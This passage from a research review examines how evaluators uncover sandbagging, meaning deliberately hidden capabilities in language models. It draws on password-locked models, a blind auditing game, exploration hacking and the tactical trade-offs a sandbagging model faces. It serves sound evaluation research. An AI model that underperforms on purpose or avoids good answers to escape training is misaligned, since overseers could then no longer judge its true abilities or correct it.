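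Later work suggests why so little training is enough. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, measured the internal activity of eleven password-locked models along the direction that best separated the locked state from the unlocked one. In a small Qwen model, the value was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. As they raised it from −28 to 68, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, then rose steeply. Across the eleven models, setting the value directly at a few layers recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance without changing the weights.

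The lock in these models works much like a switch. Learning a format can be a much bigger change, judging by OLMo-1B, whose SWAG scores were still rising at 50,000 training examples. The fact that password-locked models are easy to unlock is therefore poor evidence that a few examples will show everything a base model knows. Le and colleagues' method is also of limited use to an evaluator because it requires examples of the model performing honestly, which they got from these models by using the password.

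### A blind test

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made password-locked models harder to unlock by adding circuit breaking, which trains a model's internal states as well as its answers to differ when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still brought out the hidden abilities of both the ordinary locked model and the circuit-broken one. In programming, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators can do it.

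In those experiments, the researchers knew which models they had locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a "blue team" could detect sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test, without knowing this. A "red team" prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless given a password, and the blue team had to identify those two.

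One of the two, named Cedar, was a Llama model with 70 billion weights that imitated the 8-billion-weight version on many kinds of task. The other, Oak, underperformed only on security puzzles that it had to solve with software tools. Its password was two-space indentation in the description of the tools. It did well on the puzzles with that indentation and badly with the usual four spaces.

Without fine-tuning, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It recommended only Cedar for release. Prompts raised some honest models' scores more than Cedar's, so the team could not tell which gains were suspicious.

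In the next phase, the blue team fine-tuned models on one correct demonstration of a task, written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose above the levels it reached with its password, and the team identified it. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the security puzzles, but a later test showed that one demonstration would have raised its score by about 35 points. Demonstrations from other tasks did not raise Oak's score on the puzzles. The blue team had tried some of these, and when it saw no gain, it became less suspicious of a model it had rightly suspected before.

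Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so unlocking explains little more than a third of the 35-point gain. The rest may come from ordinary elicitation or from learning something about the puzzles. Some of it could also be luck, because the team saved the model at several stages of training and used the version with the highest test score.

Honest models also improved. One gained 10 points on a set of very hard science questions, and the unmodified 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 10 points on a reasoning test, even when the demonstration was a programming problem. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves from the demonstration. In that case, fine-tuning taught the models a very narrow skill. The team still misclassified three of the five models.

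Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on the evaluation task itself. They warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that reasons about when to underperform. Both of their underperforming models came from the same Llama model, and the tasks had clear right answers. Only one team judged the models, and it saw ten across a trial and the final game, which is too few to estimate error rates.

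### When five examples in the prompt did better

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, found that fine-tuning sometimes recovers less than a prompt. They tested locked versions of a Mistral base model and of its instruction-tuned counterpart. One of their prompting methods put five solved examples in the prompt, and another began the model's reply with a phrase promising the correct answer. Accuracy, in per cent, with the variation over five training runs, was:

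| Locked model | Reply begun for the model | Five solved examples | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Training selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, password only | 57.0 | 57.8 | 39.2 ± 11.9 | 28.2 ± 17.1 | 52.3 ± 1.0 |
| Instruction-tuned, password only | 50.3 | 51.4 | 21.5 ± 11.0 | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 51.6 ± 1.7 |
| Base, circuit-broken | 60.8 | 26.8 | 55.2 ± 5.2 | 58.4 ± 2.3 | 57.1 ± 3.2 |
| Instruction-tuned, circuit-broken | 25.4 | 28.1 | 34.0 ± 10.6 | 29.4 ± 10.7 | 39.2 ± 5.8 |

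The password-locked base model scored 58% with five examples in the prompt and 39% after LoRA fine-tuning. The circuit-broken base model did better with fine-tuning than with the examples. An evaluator who used only one of these methods would have badly underestimated one of the two models.

Fine-tuning probably did poorly largely because there was so little training. Niyigaba and colleagues applied the methods from their main experiments, which used four demonstrations, to these locked models. Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred to unlock MMLU, a multiple-choice test. In the main experiments, four ordinary models were instructed to answer wrongly, and fine-tuning on four demonstrations usually worked better than putting five examples in the prompt. On MMLU, for example, a Llama model scored 74% after LoRA training and 20% with the examples. Qwen3-32B was the exception, scoring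 57% after training and 73% with the examples.

The last column shows that a low score after fine-tuning can come from the training method. Niyigaba and colleagues worked with attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. They picked out the heads whose connections to related heads weakened most when the model underperformed, switched them off, and trained a small adjustment to them, using the same number of demonstrations as full fine-tuning. The password-locked base model scored 52% with this method and 28% with full fine-tuning, and its scores varied far less between runs with this method. Four demonstrations were therefore enough to bring out the ability, but ordinary fine-tuning often failed to do so.

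### The same information in another format

A chess experiment with GPT-3.5 suggests that the result of fine-tuning can also depend on how a prompt arranges the same information. The model had to choose the next move in a game, given one of two kinds of prompt. One kind listed all the moves so far in a single block of standard notation. The other gave each move as a separate chat message, alternating between user and assistant.

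Before fine-tuning, even prompts that nearly always produced an answer in the form of a move led to illegal moves about 5% to 25% of the time. Fine-tuning on good moves largely removed the differences among the single-block prompts, but models trained on chat turns still made more illegal moves than those trained on single blocks. The difference in the quality of their legal moves was less clear. All the fine-tuned models made illegal moves more often than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a sister model that continues text instead of chatting, which made them at most about 0.25% of the time.

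Other researchers replied that this may be peculiar to chess. GPT-3.5 had probably read a huge number of games in exactly this notation, so a different format could be unusually hard for it. More training might have closed the gap, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service may have trained only a small adapter. These are fair objections to a general claim that fine-tuning fails, but they are less reassuring for an evaluator, who also has a limited number of examples and may have to use the developer's fine-tuning service.

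The better arrangement for chess was already better before fine-tuning, and Singh, Singha and colleagues found the same for most of the data formats they compared in *Asking language models how to represent data for fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned three models, with 3.8 to 7 billion weights, on six tasks involving tables, databases and graphs, and wrote the same data in several formats. Each task had roughly 5,000 to 6,500 training examples, except that the three graph tasks shared one training set. In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and task, the format that worked best before fine-tuning, with three solved examples in the prompt, was also the best or tied for best afterwards.

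Fine-tuning removed some differences between table formats. On Excel formulas, two formats that differed only in whether the column names came first or last gave different scores before training and the same scores after it. But the best format varied from model to model, and models did not reliably do better with the formats they chose more often when writing out the data themselves.

An evaluator can therefore try several formats with a few solved examples and fine-tune on the best one, which takes few resources. This is less likely to work when a base model scores at chance in every format, as OLMo-1B did with lettered questions, because the evaluator then can't use the scores to choose a format. Singh and colleagues' models were also small, and some formats scored so close together that choosing the best one made little difference.

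### When fine-tuning gives an upper bound

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what has to be true for a score after fine-tuning to be a safe upper estimate of what a model will do in use. It assumes that the model and its surroundings stay the same, and it concentrates on sandbagging. The argument has three premises:

- If the model would underperform on the test, it would also underperform on the training tasks.
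- Underperforming makes the training loss higher or the reward lower.
- When it does, training removes the underperformance.

Cedar fits the first premise, since it underperformed broadly and a demonstration from almost any task improved the others. Oak does not, because training it on other tasks gave it nothing to correct. Training on the test task itself worked for Oak, but Redwood Research points out that a model may then learn the skill from the training, as most models did with noughts and crosses. Using different tasks for training avoids this but may miss a hidden ability in a model like Oak.

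Whether training penalizes underperformance depends on the quality of the demonstrations. Training on demonstrations from Llama-7B rewarded the locked model for matching answers worse than its own best ones. Human demonstrations could have the same effect on a model that is better than people at a task or succeeds in a different way. Redwood Research gives the example of AI agents that checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did when working on research problems. Training such agents to work like people could make them worse at the task.

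The premise that training removes whatever it penalizes held up well with one demonstration in programming, but poorly with four demonstrations on multiple-choice questions. In reinforcement learning, a model could also escape correction by deliberately avoiding good answers, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Redwood Research thinks evaluators could often counter this by telling the model which strategy to try.

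Redwood Research also argues that a sandbagging model faces a trade-off: underperforming on only a few tasks looks suspicious, but underperforming on many makes training more likely to remove the behaviour. The blind test partly supports this. The blue team suspected Oak on the security puzzles before any fine-tuning, but Cedar went unnoticed until a single demonstration exposed it.

The premises are easiest to meet when the only obstacle is an unfamiliar answer format. The model then faces this obstacle in every training example and test question, training penalizes the errors it causes, and examples from another subject can correct them without supplying answers to the test questions. Even so, the score after training may not be an upper bound on what the model knows. For example, OLMo-1B scored lower on PIQA after format training than it did under sequence scoring without training.

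### Evaluators' practice

METR's guidelines require at least basic fine-tuning, so that the model follows instructions and uses its tools properly. Evaluators then improve its performance on one set of tasks and measure it on another, and sort the remaining failures by how easy they would be to fix:

| Kind of failure | Example | What to do about it on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a little training would fix it on nearly any task | Not following a simple format | Repair it and run the task again, or count the run as a success |
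| Trade-off: a fix for one task may cause trouble on others | Checking each step so carefully that the budget runs out | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it beforehand and leave what remains |
| Real: no obvious fix | Not understanding a technical subject | Try to fix it beforehand and leave what remains |

In the simple score formula, evaluators should bring e, the share of known answers that the model can express, close to 1 and treat any remaining shortfall in the score as a limit on k, the share it knows. The test for a spurious failure is useful because it requires the fix to work across tasks. The OLMo-1B model trained only on SWAG would not pass this test, because it learned to pick letters on SWAG but still did badly at copying colours. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or checked that the three kinds of failure are distinct.

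Greenblatt and colleagues report that by 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned to use fine-tuning in their evaluations. They also criticize Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which tested the model for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If the earlier model was much weaker at these tasks, its demonstrations could have held Claude 3 back, as Llama-7B's demonstrations held back the model trained on them.

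### What a failed attempt shows

METR suggests checking an evaluation procedure on a password-locked model. The check matters because a failed attempt is stronger evidence that an ability is absent when the method usually reveals abilities that are present. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a hidden ability, and that fine-tuning clearly raises the scores of 10% of models without it. A failed attempt lowers the chance to about 2% if fine-tuning would reveal the ability 95% of the time, but only to about 19% if it would reveal the ability half the time.

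The success rate for password-locked models is probably too high for this calculation, because their abilities seem unusually easy to recover. The rate also applies only to similar training. Success with one demonstration in programming is weak evidence about how well four demonstrations work on multiple-choice questions, and a method that used demonstrations from other tasks unlocked Cedar but not Oak.

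A failed fine-tuning attempt is therefore good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the demonstrations were at least as good as the model's best work, came from the task itself, and were numerous enough for that kind of answer. The evaluator should also have tried more than one format and prompted the model with solved examples, since both can reveal abilities that a particular fine-tuning run misses. Even then, longer training might still teach the model the ability. That took more than 10,000 steps for models whose pretraining data had left a subject out, but someone with the weights and enough data might be willing to do it.

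A successful attempt is ambiguous too. If fine-tuning raises the scores of 40% of models without a hidden ability, as could easily happen on a test like noughts and crosses, then in the same example a clear gain raises the chance that a model has a hidden ability only from 30% to about 50%. Measuring how much the model had to learn, for instance by excess description length, could help distinguish a recovered ability from a new one. A weak base model resembles neither a password-locked model nor an ordinary model with poor prompts. Its score may stay low after fine-tuning because it has little ability to bring out, because it needs more practice with the format, or because it rarely produces an answer worth rewarding, and a single failed attempt is not enough to determine which.
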